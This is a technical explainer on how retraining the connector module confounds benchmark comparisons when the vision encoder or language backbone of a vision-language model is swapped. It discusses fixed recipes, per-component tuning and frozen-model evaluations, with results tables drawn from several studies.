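# Connector retraining as a confound when vision encoders or language backbones are swapped

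## What has to be retrained when one part of a vision-language model is replaced

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and a text, usually a question, and writes a text in reply. Most research groups build one from two pretrained networks: a vision encoder, which turns an image into a sequence of feature vectors, and a language backbone, a language model that reads the image features and the text and writes the answer. Between the two they train a small module, the connector. Researchers often compare encoders or language backbones through component swaps, in which they replace one part and see whether the benchmark score goes up. But a connector works only between the two models present during its training, so every swap includes new training. The new score therefore reflects both the quality of the new part and how well that training happened to suit it.

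The strongest commercial systems have partly abandoned this design. The survey *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026 version) places recent GPT, Gemini and Claude models among those that pretrain a single network on text and images together, where the connector shrinks or disappears. This design remains the norm in models that still join separately pretrained parts. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) traces the same pipeline from LLaVA, the 2023 open model whose recipe many later studies copy, through Molmo and InternVL to the Qwen-VL series.

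### One image, three parts

In notation adapted from Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Prismatic VLMs*, the whole computation fits on one line:

LM([F(V(image)); text])

V is the vision encoder, F the connector and LM the language backbone. For example, the input might be a photograph of some dogs with the question "How many dogs are there?", and the encoder might be CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The software scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels. CLIP divides it into a 24-by-24 grid of squares, each 14 pixels wide, and outputs a vector of 1024 numbers for each square, so V(image) is a table of 576 rows and 1024 columns. The connector turns each row into a vector of 4096 numbers, called a visual token, because Vicuna-7B, a common language backbone in these studies, represents each word piece as a vector of that length. The backbone looks up such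 a vector for every word piece of the question. The semicolon in the formula joins the two sequences end to end. The backbone reads the result as if it were all text and writes its answer one word piece at a time.

The simple kind of connector, a projector, is a linear layer or a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of linear layers with a nonlinear function between them. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026), in *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, write out the usual two-layer version:

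F(x) = W₂ GELU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is one feature vector from the encoder, and GELU is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each number separately. W₁ has one column for each number in an encoder feature vector and one row for each number in a backbone vector. W₂ is square and has the same number of rows as W₁. The connector applies the same weights to all 576 feature vectors.

### What each training stage changes

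Training usually runs in two stages. Both minimise the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the correct text, but they use different data and update different weights. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard division, in which the alignment stage updates only the connector and instruction tuning updates both the connector and the language backbone.

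The connector starts the alignment stage with random weights and is trained, typically on image captions, while the language backbone stays frozen. The error signal passes back through the backbone and adjusts the connector until it outputs vectors from which that particular backbone can produce the caption. Instruction tuning then trains the connector and backbone together on questions and answers about images, so that they adapt to each other. The encoder commonly stays frozen in both stages.

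*Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) reports a typical encoder swap, in which the researchers kept everything in LLaVA-1.5 except the encoder. For each candidate, they trained the connector on 558,000 image-caption pairs, then the connector and the language backbone on 665,000 instruction examples, with one pass through each set. The learning rate, which scales the size of each weight update, was 0.001 in the first stage (alignment) and 0.00002 in the second (instruction tuning). Encoders with 14-pixel patches received 336-pixel images, and encoders with 16-pixel patches received 384-pixel images. Both combinations yield 576 visual tokens, which keeps the sequence length constant but gives some encoders larger images than others.

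Recipes vary a good deal around this pattern. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla drop the alignment stage and train a randomly initialised connector together with the backbone from the start. The *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) describes three stages for fitting its encoder to the language model. The first trains only the connector, the second trains the encoder and connector, and the third is a broader stage on understanding and reasoning tasks. Swapping the encoder under such a recipe also means repeating part of the encoder's own training.

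After an encoder swap, keeping the tuned language backbone and repeating only the alignment stage would give the old encoder an advantage, because instruction tuning has already fitted that backbone to the old encoder's visual tokens. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla therefore start every run from the original pretrained language model. Swapping the language backbone necessarily discards the earlier instruction tuning, because that tuning consists of changes to the weights being replaced.

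### Why the old connector does not fit

The most obvious obstacle is that the dimensions may not match. A W₁ built for 1024-dimensional features cannot multiply 1152-dimensional ones, and W₂ has to produce vectors of the width that the language backbone accepts. In *LangBridge*, Liao, Niu and colleagues (2025) give this mismatch as one reason why an MLP connector needs retraining whenever the language backbone changes. They add that the distribution of the features also shifts from one backbone to the next.

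The old connector fails with a new encoder even when the feature widths match, because positions in a feature vector have no fixed meaning across encoders. Suppose the same rotation Q is applied to all of an encoder's features x. No information is lost, and a new connector with W₁Qᵀ as its first matrix would produce exactly the old outputs, since QᵀQx = x. The old connector would instead compute W₁Qx and pass meaningless input to the language backbone. The model's score would collapse although the features are as good as before. Two encoders from separate training runs differ by much more than a rotation.

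In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) wanted to move a connector trained for a Kimi language model to models of the Qwen3 family. The two vocabularies share 95,369 tokens (words and word pieces), and the team used least squares to fit the best affine map, a matrix plus a constant vector, from each shared token's vector in one model to its vector in the other. On validation data, the remaining squared error was 0.77 to 0.89 of the squared length of the target vectors, where a map that output only zeros would score 1. An affine map can undo a rotation, shift or rescaling, so these differences don't explain most of the mismatch. The measure is somewhat indirect because word vectors stand in for visual tokens. In GLM-5.2, another language model in the study, the connector's outputs were hardly closer to any word's vector than random vectors were.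 Lee and colleagues used the mapped connector only as a starting point for further training.

Two related cases point the same way. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) studies soft prompts, which are input vectors trained to steer a model in place of written instructions. Vectors trained on Qwen3-VL-8B and loaded into Qwen3.5-9B without conversion lost most, but not all, of their benefit. This is an analogy, since no connector was involved, but visual tokens also enter a language backbone as input vectors. *Retrofitting Recurrent Vision-Language Models from Pretrained Backbones* (2026) offers a closer case. Its training scheme prunes a language backbone, retrains it on text and then retrains the connector. The connector needs retraining even though the new backbone is a modified copy of the old one, because the pruned backbone's internal representations have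 drifted from those of the original.

Some methods shorten the retraining but do not eliminate it. *VPGTrans* (2023) initializes the new connector from the old one using a map between word vectors, then trains only the connector for one epoch at five times the normal learning rate. Liao and colleagues changed the connector's output to a set of weights over 19,200 vocabulary items shared by the LLaMA and Qwen models. These weights can combine the word vectors of any backbone whose vocabulary includes those items, whatever the backbone's width. A new backbone therefore needs no new alignment stage, but it still goes through instruction tuning.

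A swap can also change the size of the connector. Ignoring the biases b₁ and b₂, a two-layer MLP connector has (encoder width × backbone width) + (backbone width)² weights:

- From 1024 to 4096: 4,194,304 + 16,777,216 = 20,971,520, about 21.0 million.
- From 1024 to 2048: 2,097,152 + 4,194,304 = 6,291,456, about 6.3 million.

Replacing a backbone of width 4096 with one of width 2048 shrinks the connector to less than a third of its size, even though its design stays the same. Swapping the encoder changes the connector's size much less. Using features of 1152 numbers instead of 1024 would add about half a million weights to the 21.0 million, or 2.5%, because the encoder's width enters only the first product, while the backbone's width also enters as a square.

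### Two effects of the same swap

S(v, l, r, seed) is the benchmark score of a model with encoder v and language backbone l, trained with recipe r and the given seed. The recipe covers everything about training except the swapped part: data, stages, freezing choices, learning rates, number of steps and connector design. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the connector's starting weights and the order of the data.

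The formula includes the seed because it helps determine which connector retraining produces. Gröger and colleagues trained two connectors on the same 558,000 captions from different random starting weights. Each scored about 80 on CIDEr, which measures how closely generated captions agree with human ones, but a connector made by averaging their weights scored 0.7. Retraining evidently finds one of many workable connectors. The two trained connectors' similar scores are reassuring, but one pair of runs is little evidence of how much scores vary between seeds on other tasks, so a careful comparison averages over several seeds. Let S̄(v, l, r) be that average.

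Replacing encoder A by encoder B then has two different effects:

- The fixed-recipe effect is S̄(B, l, r) − S̄(A, l, r), with the same recipe r on both sides.
- The best-recipe effect is the highest S̄(B, l, r) over all recipes under consideration, minus the highest S̄(A, l, r) over the same recipes.

The definitions for a language backbone swap are the same with v held constant and l changed. The two effects can have opposite signs, as in this table of invented scores:

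| Invented scores | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Best of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | 62 | 60 | 62 |
| Encoder B | 58 | 65 | 65 |
| B minus A | −4 | +5 | +3 |

Someone who ran only recipe 1 would report that A is better by 4 points, while someone who tuned the recipe for each encoder would report that B is better by 3, and both would be right about what they measured. The difference between −4 and +5 is an interaction, the amount by which one factor's effect depends on the setting of another. Statistical models that divide up scores include a term for it.

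Such reversals occur in practice. Gröger and colleagues took several pairs of encoder and language backbone and prepared the connector in three ways before identical instruction tuning: with the usual alignment stage on captions, with no alignment stage, and with PORTAL, their own method, which computes the connector's weights from summary statistics of the image features and word vectors. They averaged the scores over 16 benchmarks. SigLIP is an image-text encoder similar to CLIP.

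| Backbone and encoder | Alignment stage | No alignment stage | PORTAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B, CLIP | 48.0 | 44.9 | 47.4 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B, SigLIP | 49.0 | 40.5 | 48.7 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, CLIP | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CLIP | 52.6 | 48.6 | 51.7 |

SigLIP beats CLIP by 1.0 point with an alignment stage and loses by 4.4 without one. Both encoders do best with the alignment stage, so the best-recipe effect is +1.0 for SigLIP. The ranking of the language backbones also reverses, with Qwen leading LLaMA by 1.8 points with the alignment stage and trailing by 1.8 without it. The best-recipe effect depends on which recipes are tried. Adding PORTAL, which is the best recipe for LLaMA but not for Qwen, reduces Qwen's lead under best recipes from 1.8 points to 0.4.

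The reported 95% intervals, roughly ±0.6 points, account for the choice of test questions but not the seed. A separate ablation in the same work gives the LLaMA and CLIP pair 51.3 with the alignment stage and 51.4 without it, compared with 50.8 and 50.4 in the main results. Differences of half a point are therefore best treated as ties, and even SigLIP's 1.0-point lead could be noise. Its 4.4-point deficit without an alignment stage is far too large to dismiss as noise, and Qwen and LLaMA still change places when the ablation's figures are used.

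### A nuisance, or part of the effect

A comparison is confounded when something besides the factor of interest differs between the two sides and also affects the outcome. Comparisons between published vision-language models are confounded because, as *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) points out, the models differ in data, architecture and compute all at once, so their scores cannot isolate the effect of any single choice. A swap experiment within one laboratory can remove those differences, but not the retrained connector, because the new encoder leads to a new connector, which then affects the score. Statisticians call such a variable a mediator, and whether to remove its influence depends on the question being asked.

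When researchers want to know whether encoder B preserves more of the image than encoder A, a badly trained connector can mislead them because it lowers B's score for a reason unrelated to B's features. Brown and colleagues argue that the encoder's learning rate may have been too small in a 2025 study by Shukor and colleagues, which found that models without a vision encoder matched or slightly outperformed models with one. If so, the comparison partly measured the effect of undertraining the encoder. This criticism concerns the encoder's training rather than a connector's, but in both cases an unsuitable training setting can make a component look inferior.

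Now suppose a developer is choosing an encoder for a product, where it will always run with a connector. If B's features are hard to connect, that is a disadvantage of choosing B, and a comparison that corrected for it would mislead the developer. The retrained connector is therefore part of the effect here. The best-recipe effect is not always the right one to use, however. If the developer's budget allows only recipe 1 in the invented table, the relevant number is −4, and the +3 applies only to developers with more computing time.

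Researchers who want a fair comparison have four views to choose from:

- A single recipe, the same for every candidate, isolates the component.
- Both pretrained models should stay frozen throughout, so that training can change nothing except the connector.
- Each component needs the training that suits it best, because a shared recipe favours whichever part its designers tuned it on.
- Components can be compared without retraining, through measurements that need no new connector.

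## The view that one fixed recipe isolates a component

Supporters of the fixed recipe change one component, train every version the same way and attribute any change in the score to the new component. *OneVision-Encoder* (2026) makes a strong version of this claim. Its comparison with SigLIP2, the successor to SigLIP, uses the same language backbone and the same roughly 1.5 million instruction examples for every encoder. The paper concludes that this isolates the encoder's contribution and avoids confounding from, among other things, "differing alignment procedures". This view assumes, however, that the same procedure works about equally well for every encoder.

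Using one fixed recipe has practical advantages. The LLaVA-1.5 recipe is public, including its data and learning rates, so anyone can repeat a comparison or add an encoder to it. It also takes little compute. Karamcheti and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in less than nine hours on eight A100 GPUs, or under 72 GPU-hours per candidate. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind, covering 70 encoders combined with three small language backbones, with all 210 models trained using one LLaVA-style recipe. Testing five learning rates per combination would have required 1,050 training runs. Yang, Tang and colleagues consider the compute for even one run per combination prohibitive as the number of candidates grows.

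A fixed recipe also limits the researchers' discretion. Researchers who tune each candidate separately have to decide when to stop, and may well try harder with their own encoder than with a rival's. Using settings that another group has already published makes such bias difficult.

### How Prismatic set the pattern

In 2024, Karamcheti and colleagues retrained LLaVA v1.5 in new code and checked the result against the original before running their own comparisons. This reproduction, which used CLIP at 336 pixels, Vicuna v1.5 and images padded to a square, became the baseline for the rest of the study. Each later experiment on encoders, language backbones or data changed one thing about the baseline. The team changed the baseline itself once, dropping the alignment stage because of the results of a test of training stages. Their encoder comparison therefore trains a new connector and the language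 backbone together from the start.

They also fixed the random initialisation and the batch order, so both encoders receive the same examples in the same order. This removes one source of accidental differences. The connectors' starting weights still differ when the encoders have different feature widths, and using a single seed leaves the variation in scores between seeds unmeasured.

The evaluation covered 12 benchmarks. Four contain open questions about images, four require the model to locate a described object by giving box coordinates, and four contain closed questions about counting, spatial relations, diagrams and objects that may not be in the picture. The encoders compared were CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 (which learned from images alone) and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs. All four received images of 224 by 224 pixels. In the table, VQAv2 has general questions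 about photographs, TextVQA has questions about writing in the image, RefCOCO tests location and TallyQA tests counting. The last column is the unweighted mean of all 12 published scores.

| Encoder | VQAv2 | TextVQA | RefCOCO | TallyQA | Mean of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 76.3 | 40.5 | 57.9 | 63.0 | 57.8 |
| CLIP | 75.3 | 36.6 | 59.9 | 59.1 | 56.9 |
| ImageNet classifier | 68.3 | 12.3 | 43.2 | 53.0 | 46.5 |
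| DINOv2 | 66.3 | 12.6 | 28.7 | 57.1 | 42.5 |

The two encoders trained on images with text beat the other two by a wide margin, and Karamcheti and colleagues report p = 7.11e-8 for the difference. SigLIP's small lead over CLIP is harder to interpret because the encoders differ in size. To use the same resolution for all four encoders, the team chose a version of SigLIP with 400 million parameters, compared with 307 million for the standard size. The ImageNet model cuts images into patches 16 pixels wide, instead of 14 for the others, so it gives the language backbone 196 visual tokens instead of 256.

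Even the wide gap has more than one possible cause. The most obvious is the training method, but the team also suggests the training images. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on sketches, diagrams and animated graphics from the internet, which the training images of DINOv2 and the ImageNet model lack. Swapping encoders changes both the training method and the training images, so a comparison under the fixed recipe cannot separate their effects.

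### What the p-values measure

A two-point difference may be large on one benchmark and trivial on another. Karamcheti and colleagues therefore convert each score s into a z-score, (s − m)/d, where m is the mean and d the standard deviation of that benchmark's scores over all models in the study. To judge a design choice, they put the models with the default option in one set and the models with the alternative in another, pair them across the two sets and take the differences in z-score. A one-sided t-test then compares the average difference with its uncertainty:

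t = (mean of the differences) / (their standard deviation / √n)

Here n is the number of differences. The p-value is the probability of a t value at least this large if the true average difference were zero, and the team counts p-values below 0.01 as significant.

The meaning of the t-test's p-value depends on where the n differences come from. The study gives a p-value of 0.00496 for training over two passes through the data instead of one, yet its results list only one model of each kind. Averaging each model's scores first would leave a single difference, which is too few for a t-test, so the test must count each benchmark separately. A small p-value then means that one group of trained models beat another consistently across benchmarks. It does not give the chance that the ranking would survive retraining with a different seed, and the study offers no other estimate of that because it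 reports every configuration once.

Counting benchmarks separately also somewhat overstates the evidence, because their results are not independent. In the reproduction of LLaVA v1.5, the 7B model scored 4.9 to 6.7 points higher than the original on all four location benchmarks, while the 13B model scored 1.1 to 2.0 points lower on all four. Each reproduction nominally used the same recipe as its original, so the differences must come from chance or from details of the code. Because these differences moved all four benchmarks together, one lucky run can look like four agreeing results. Another of the 12 benchmarks, on spatial relations, doesn't help compare the encoders, because all four scored exactly 51.47, about what a model would get by always giving the more common of two answers.

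The main result still holds, because CLIP leads DINOv2 by 31 points on RefCOCO and by 24 on TextVQA, far more than the reproduction differed from the original on any benchmark. But CLIP leads SigLIP by only 2 points on RefCOCO, and SigLIP leads overall by 0.9. Differences of that size could easily change sign in a second run.

Outside the encoder comparison, the experiments on image processing, language backbones, training time and added data all use one trained model as their baseline, the 7B anchor without an alignment stage. If that run scored a little low by chance, every alternative would look slightly better than it is.

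### More encoders and more language backbones

Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-MORE*, applied the same idea to newer components. They kept LLaVA-1.5's hyperparameters and two training stages, a two-layer MLP connector and the training data, and left the encoder frozen. With CLIP as the encoder, they trained five language backbones: Gemma-2-2B, Phi-4-3.8B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, a version of that LLaMA model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Gemma-2-9B. They then varied the encoder only for Phi-4-3.8B and Gemma-2-9B, the small and medium-sized models that had done best with CLIP. The study covers 13 of the 25 combinations of five encoders and five language backbones.

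| Encoder | Image width | Visual tokens | Phi-4: GQA | Phi-4: TextVQA | Gemma-2: GQA | Gemma-2: TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 336 | 576 | 62.1 | 54.0 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| DINOv2 | 224 | 256 | 60.9 | 41.4 | 63.1 | 48.1 |
| SigLIP | 384 | 729 | 63.6 | 57.6 | 64.8 | 63.9 |
| SigLIP2 | 384 | 729 | 63.4 | 59.7 | 65.6 | 66.7 |

GQA consists of questions about the objects in a scene and their relations. The fifth encoder, a DINOv2 variant with extra input tokens called registers, did no better than plain DINOv2 on either of these benchmarks. SigLIP beat CLIP on all 13 benchmark scores with Phi-4 and on 9 of 13 with Gemma-2. DINOv2 trailed on almost every score, but one of its two versions came first with each language backbone on the cognition part of the MME benchmark.

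The encoders rank in nearly the same order with both language backbones, which is reassuring, but DINOv2 had smaller images than CLIP in LLaVA-MORE. The Prismatic runs by Karamcheti and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this matters. Giving CLIP images of 336 pixels instead of 224 raised GQA by 1.0 point and TextVQA by 7.8. DINOv2 trails CLIP in LLaVA-MORE by 1.1 to 1.2 points on GQA and 12.6 on TextVQA, so resolution could account for nearly all of the first gap and more than half of the second. DINOv2 also lost to CLIP at equal resolution in the Prismatic runs, so the direction of the result is fairly safe, but its size is less certain. The TextVQA gap in those runs was 24 points, almost twice the gap in LLaVA-MORE, even though DINOv2's smaller images in LLaVA-MORE should have made the gap larger there. The two studies use different language backbones and differ in whether they include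 an alignment stage. Either difference might be responsible, so neither gap can be assumed to hold under another recipe.

### Holding the encoder's own training fixed as well

Prismatic left open whether CLIP owes its lead to its training method or its training images. Answering that requires control over how the encoders are trained. CLIP's original training processed 12.8 billion image-text pairs, counting repeats, while DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, processed 384 million images. For *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of encoder as small vision transformers (ViT-B/16), with 20 passes through the same 10 million images and the same optimiser and learning rate. Only CLIP received the captions. A linear classifier on the frozen features recognised ImageNet categories about equally well with either encoder, reaching 65.8% with CLIP and 66.4%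 with DINO.

Liu and colleagues then put both into LLaVA-1.5 under identical settings and tested the resulting models on VMCBench, a collection of 20 datasets converted to multiple-choice questions. They repeated the comparison with Qwen2-7B in place of Vicuna-7B.

| Accuracy (%) | General | Reasoning | Documents and charts | Reading text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, CLIP | 46.2 | 41.2 | 33.2 | 47.5 | 41.4 |
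| Vicuna, DINO | 46.2 | 41.5 | 33.1 | 40.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2, CLIP | 57.9 | 47.7 | 40.6 | 51.4 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2, DINO | 54.0 | 47.6 | 39.9 | 47.6 | 47.7 |

With Vicuna, the encoders perform about equally except at reading text in images, where CLIP leads by 7.5 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that captions teach an encoder to represent written text. The otherwise similar results also lend some support to the suspicion that training images explain much of the wide gap in Prismatic, although DINO is not DINOv2 and these encoders are far smaller in scale than the published ones. They name the 10 million images as the main limitation of their study.

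With Qwen2, CLIP still wins, but its lead in reading text shrinks to 3.8 points and it gains a 3.9-point lead on general questions, where it had none before. The researchers suggest that Qwen2 makes better use of the information CLIP captures about what an image shows. That may be so, but each combination was apparently trained only once, and the new language backbone also came with a new connector. The average gap with Vicuna is only 0.7 points, and two modified versions of CLIP from the same study, one with SigLIP's training objective and one with a pretrained text encoder, fell 0.6 and 0.9 points below the standard version.

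The control is slightly loose because the researchers evaluated a checkpoint every 500 steps, chose the best one on the validation questions and reported its score on those same questions. Two encoders could therefore end up with different amounts of training, which is a mild form of tuning for each component. Choosing the maximum of several noisy scores also biases both results upwards.

### A recipe tuned on CLIP and Vicuna

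The main objection to all these comparisons is that the designers of LLaVA-1.5 chose the shared settings while working with CLIP, Vicuna and an MLP connector, and those settings may not suit other parts. At least one setting is known to depend on the connector. According to *LLaVA-c* (2025), LLaVA-1.5 halved the learning rate of the alignment stage because it had replaced a linear connector with an MLP. Later studies use the same settings with quite different models. *MobileCLIP2* (2025), for instance, compares encoders using Qwen2-7B as the language backbone, but keeps the learning rates, batch sizes and single pass through the data that LLaVA-1.5 used with Vicuna.

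The best connector training settings can differ even between encoders trained with the same method. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) describes replacing the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 with another CLIP trained on the public LAION-400M dataset. The researchers kept the recommended settings except for the peak learning rate in the alignment stage, where they found 0.0001 more effective than the usual 0.001. They do not report how much this improved the score, so the result is evidence that the best settings depend on the encoder, but it does not show that tuning them would change how encoders rank.

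Prismatic contains a more telling case. Karamcheti and colleagues joined DINOv2's features to CLIP's in every visual token. If the connector's first matrix gives DINOv2's features zero weight, the connector is the same as one for CLIP alone, so weights exist with which the combined model does exactly as well as the CLIP model. But training did not produce weights that did as well on TextVQA, where the score fell from 49.7 to 15.7, or from 44.5 to 15.2 when the team padded the images instead of stretching them. Training had not failed altogether, because the combined model improved at locating objects, from 65.3 to 71.1 on RefCOCO. The drop on TextVQA cannot be due to information missing from the features, because CLIP's features were all still there. Adding DINOv2 to SigLIP under the same recipe lowered the TextVQA score by less than 3 points.

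The results of Yang and colleagues also include some suspiciously low scores. SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 at 512 pixels averages 54.5 over 11 benchmarks with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which ranks fourth among the 210 models. With Qwen3-1.7B it averages 39.2 and ranks 122nd. Qwen3-1.7B averages 52.6 with the 384-pixel version of the same encoder and 52.5 with a slightly larger SigLIP2 encoder at 512 pixels, so neither the encoder family nor the resolution explains the drop. Most likely this one run trained badly, either because the recipe did not suit the combination or because of an unlucky seed. Someone who had tested only Qwen3 would have dismissed one of the best encoders in the pool.

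Yang and colleagues conclude that no single encoder is best for every language backbone. A different encoder does score highest with each of the three backbones, but it leads the runner-up by only 0.5 points with Qwen3, 0.5 with Qwen2.5 and 0.07 with SmolLM2. If single runs can be off by more than 10 points, such small margins cannot establish which encoder is best for which backbone.

Defenders of the fixed recipe can reasonably reply that the direction of the bias is known. Any advantage from the LLaVA-1.5 settings should go to CLIP, yet SigLIP still beat CLIP in LLaVA-MORE. Tuning for SigLIP could only have widened its lead, though SigLIP also had larger images and about a quarter more visual tokens. This argument doesn't apply where CLIP wins. DINOv2 lost to CLIP under settings chosen for CLIP, and none of these studies shows how much of the gap better settings would close.

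Defenders can also test whether the shared setting matters. Brown and colleagues, who compared models with and without a vision encoder, set the peak learning rate by a fixed rule. All designs at a given size shared one rate, which decreased in proportion to the inverse square root of the language backbone's parameter count. With a backbone of 1.7 billion parameters, they repeated the comparison at rates from half to twice the chosen one, and the models with an encoder performed better at every rate. This is a good check and takes only a few extra runs. Its range would not have covered the tenfold reduction that suited the LAION-400M encoder, but the two cases are not strictly comparable because Brown and colleagues trained every part from scratch instead of connecting finished ones.

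## The view that both pretrained models should stay frozen

Under the LLaVA-1.5 recipe with Vicuna-7B, instruction tuning updates about 7 billion weights in the language backbone and 21 million in the connector. With so many weights to adjust, the backbone can adapt to awkward features from a poor encoder and learn which answers are common in the training data. Advocates of frozen comparisons want to prevent this. If neither pretrained model changes, every candidate encoder is paired with the same language backbone, and only the connector can compensate for weak features.

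A small connector can do little to compensate for weaknesses in the frozen models. It cannot recover image information that the encoder has discarded, and an MLP connector cannot relate one part of the image to another because it processes each feature vector separately. Freezing also matches the practical case of a developer who wants to add vision to a text model already in use without altering its weights, so the frozen score measures the performance that matters to that developer.

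Some researchers freeze only the encoder. *Let ViT Speak* (2026), for example, fine-tunes the language backbone for each encoder and presents the result as a direct measure of the visual features. Freezing the encoder prevents its further training from affecting the comparison, but the language backbone, which is much larger, can still adapt.

### How LeVLJEPA tests an encoder

Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *LeVLJEPA*, use the fully frozen version to evaluate a new way of training encoders on captioned images. CLIP and SigLIP learn contrastively, meaning that training pulls the vectors of matching images and captions together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. LeVLJEPA uses only matching pairs and learns to predict the caption's vector from the image's, and the reverse. The comparison has five steps:

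1. Train a ViT-B/16 encoder with each of the three methods on the same 92 million image-caption pairs, for a total of 819 million examples counting repeats.
2. Freeze the encoder, which turns each image into 196 feature vectors.
3. Connect it through an MLP to a frozen language backbone, either Llama-1B or Qwen-1.5B.
4. Train only the MLP, separately for each benchmark, on that benchmark's own training questions.
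5. Measure accuracy, and repeat the connector training with three seeds.

The team also ran the test with a randomly initialised encoder to see how well the connector performs without useful features. POPE, which appears in the table, consists of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture.

| Accuracy (%) | Llama: GQA | Llama: VQAv2 | Llama: POPE | Qwen: GQA | Qwen: VQAv2 | Qwen: POPE |
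|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random encoder | 36.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 | 37.0 | 43.6 | 52.4 |
| CLIP's method | 42.7 | 51.6 | 65.8 | 42.2 | 49.4 | 71.5 |
| SigLIP's method | 42.4 | 49.2 | 62.0 | 41.6 | 47.7 | 70.4 |
| LeVLJEPA | 44.6 | 54.2 | 66.9 | 43.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 |

On GQA, LeVLJEPA leads the better contrastive encoder by 1.9 points with Llama-1B and 1.5 with Qwen-1.5B. With Llama-1B, CLIP's method scores 6.3 points above a random encoder and LeVLJEPA scores 8.2 above it, almost a third more. The lead is larger on VQAv2, but on POPE with Llama-1B it is only 1.1 points, less than the standard deviation between seeds of about 2.5. The seeds vary only the connector's training, so this deviation does not measure how much the scores would change if the team pretrained the encoders again.

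SigLIP's method came first on three of four zero-shot classification tests, in which the model assigns an image to the class whose name has the closest text vector. It reached 50.8% on ImageNet, against 47.3% for CLIP's method and 42.5% for LeVLJEPA. As a frozen encoder for a language backbone, it came last on every benchmark, although it trailed CLIP's method on GQA by only 0.3 to 0.6 points, which is too small a gap to count. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the ranking reversed because zero-shot classification compares a single summary vector per image with the text, whereas a language backbone receives all 196 patch vectors, which contrastive training shapes only indirectly.

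A second experiment, which used no language model, supports this explanation. The team trained a single linear layer to label each image patch with the kind of object or surface it shows. The three encoders ranked in the same order on both datasets, with LeVLJEPA first and SigLIP's method last. The frozen scores therefore seem to reflect a real property of the patch vectors. The order is also the same with both language backbones, but this is weaker evidence because two rankings of three encoders agree by chance one time in six.

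However, Kuhn and colleagues were testing their own encoder, and freezing the models afterwards does not ensure that the encoders were pretrained on equal terms. They tuned LeVLJEPA's settings on a smaller dataset, while the contrastive encoders in the main comparison used settings published by the OpenCLIP project. They trained all three methods on batches of 4,096 examples. They note that contrastive methods usually use batches of tens of thousands and improve with larger ones, while batch size has little effect on LeVLJEPA. The contrastive encoders may therefore have performed below their best. The paper also omits the connector's size and learning rate, so readers cannot judge whether these suited all the encoders equally.

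### A frozen backbone with 743 billion parameters

Older models with frozen backbones did poorly on hard benchmarks, and researchers commonly blamed the small connector. Lee and colleagues revisited the question with a much larger backbone. They trained a connector of about 50 million parameters to link Kimi K2.6's 400-million-parameter encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. They did not compare encoders, but because both pretrained models stayed frozen, their experiments show how much difference connector training alone can make.

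The team started from Kimi's own connector and the least-squares map between the two models' word vectors, v ↦ Wv + c. The connector's last layer computes W₂h + b₂, where h is the output of the layer before it. Applying the map gives (WW₂)h + (Wb₂ + c), which is still a single linear layer, so they could build the map into the connector without adding a layer.

Training had two stages, both of which changed only the connector. The first used 131,072 conversations about images, written by another model, Kimi-K3. The answers contained no reasoning, which taught the system to skip its own. The second stage used reinforcement learning on 16,384 mathematics problems and restored the reasoning. The problems appeared only as images, so the system had to read the image to earn the reward for a correct answer.

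Lee and colleagues also ran each benchmark without the images. MMMU and its harder version MMMU-Pro contain university-level questions with figures, and BLINK tests 14 perceptual skills.

| GLM-5.2, accuracy (%) | Guessing | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4 | 63.6 | 71.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |

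The connector clearly gives GLM-5.2 some vision, but the gains are uneven. Images raised accuracy by 24.4 points on spatial relations and 20.2 on relative depth, but by only 4.1 on locating objects. On judging which of two surfaces reflects more light, the system did 14.1 points worse with the image than without it. Qwen3-32B, connected to the same encoder, scored 41.0 on that task against GLM's 28.4, so the encoder cannot be the only cause. Accuracy barely improved on questions with several images. The training data contained only single images, and 44.5% of the answers to multi-image questions were unusable, compared with 1.7% when the system saw no images.

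The team trained the connector further, using 1,000 more examples for each of nine skills. BLINK accuracy rose from 26.2% to 56.4% on finding the same point in two photographs and from 57.8% to 84.4% on judging visual similarity, but by only 5.8 points on counting. Accuracy on matching parts of objects by their function rose by 10.0 points on BLINK but fell slightly on examples held back from the additional dataset. Each result comes from one seed. The team also combined each question's images into one and scored the answer options by their probability, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table.

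The 30-point gain on matching points is a serious problem for the claim that freezing isolates the encoder. Neither model changed, so the encoder already preserved the necessary detail and GLM-5.2 could already use it. Someone who saw only the earlier score might have wrongly concluded that one of them was at fault.

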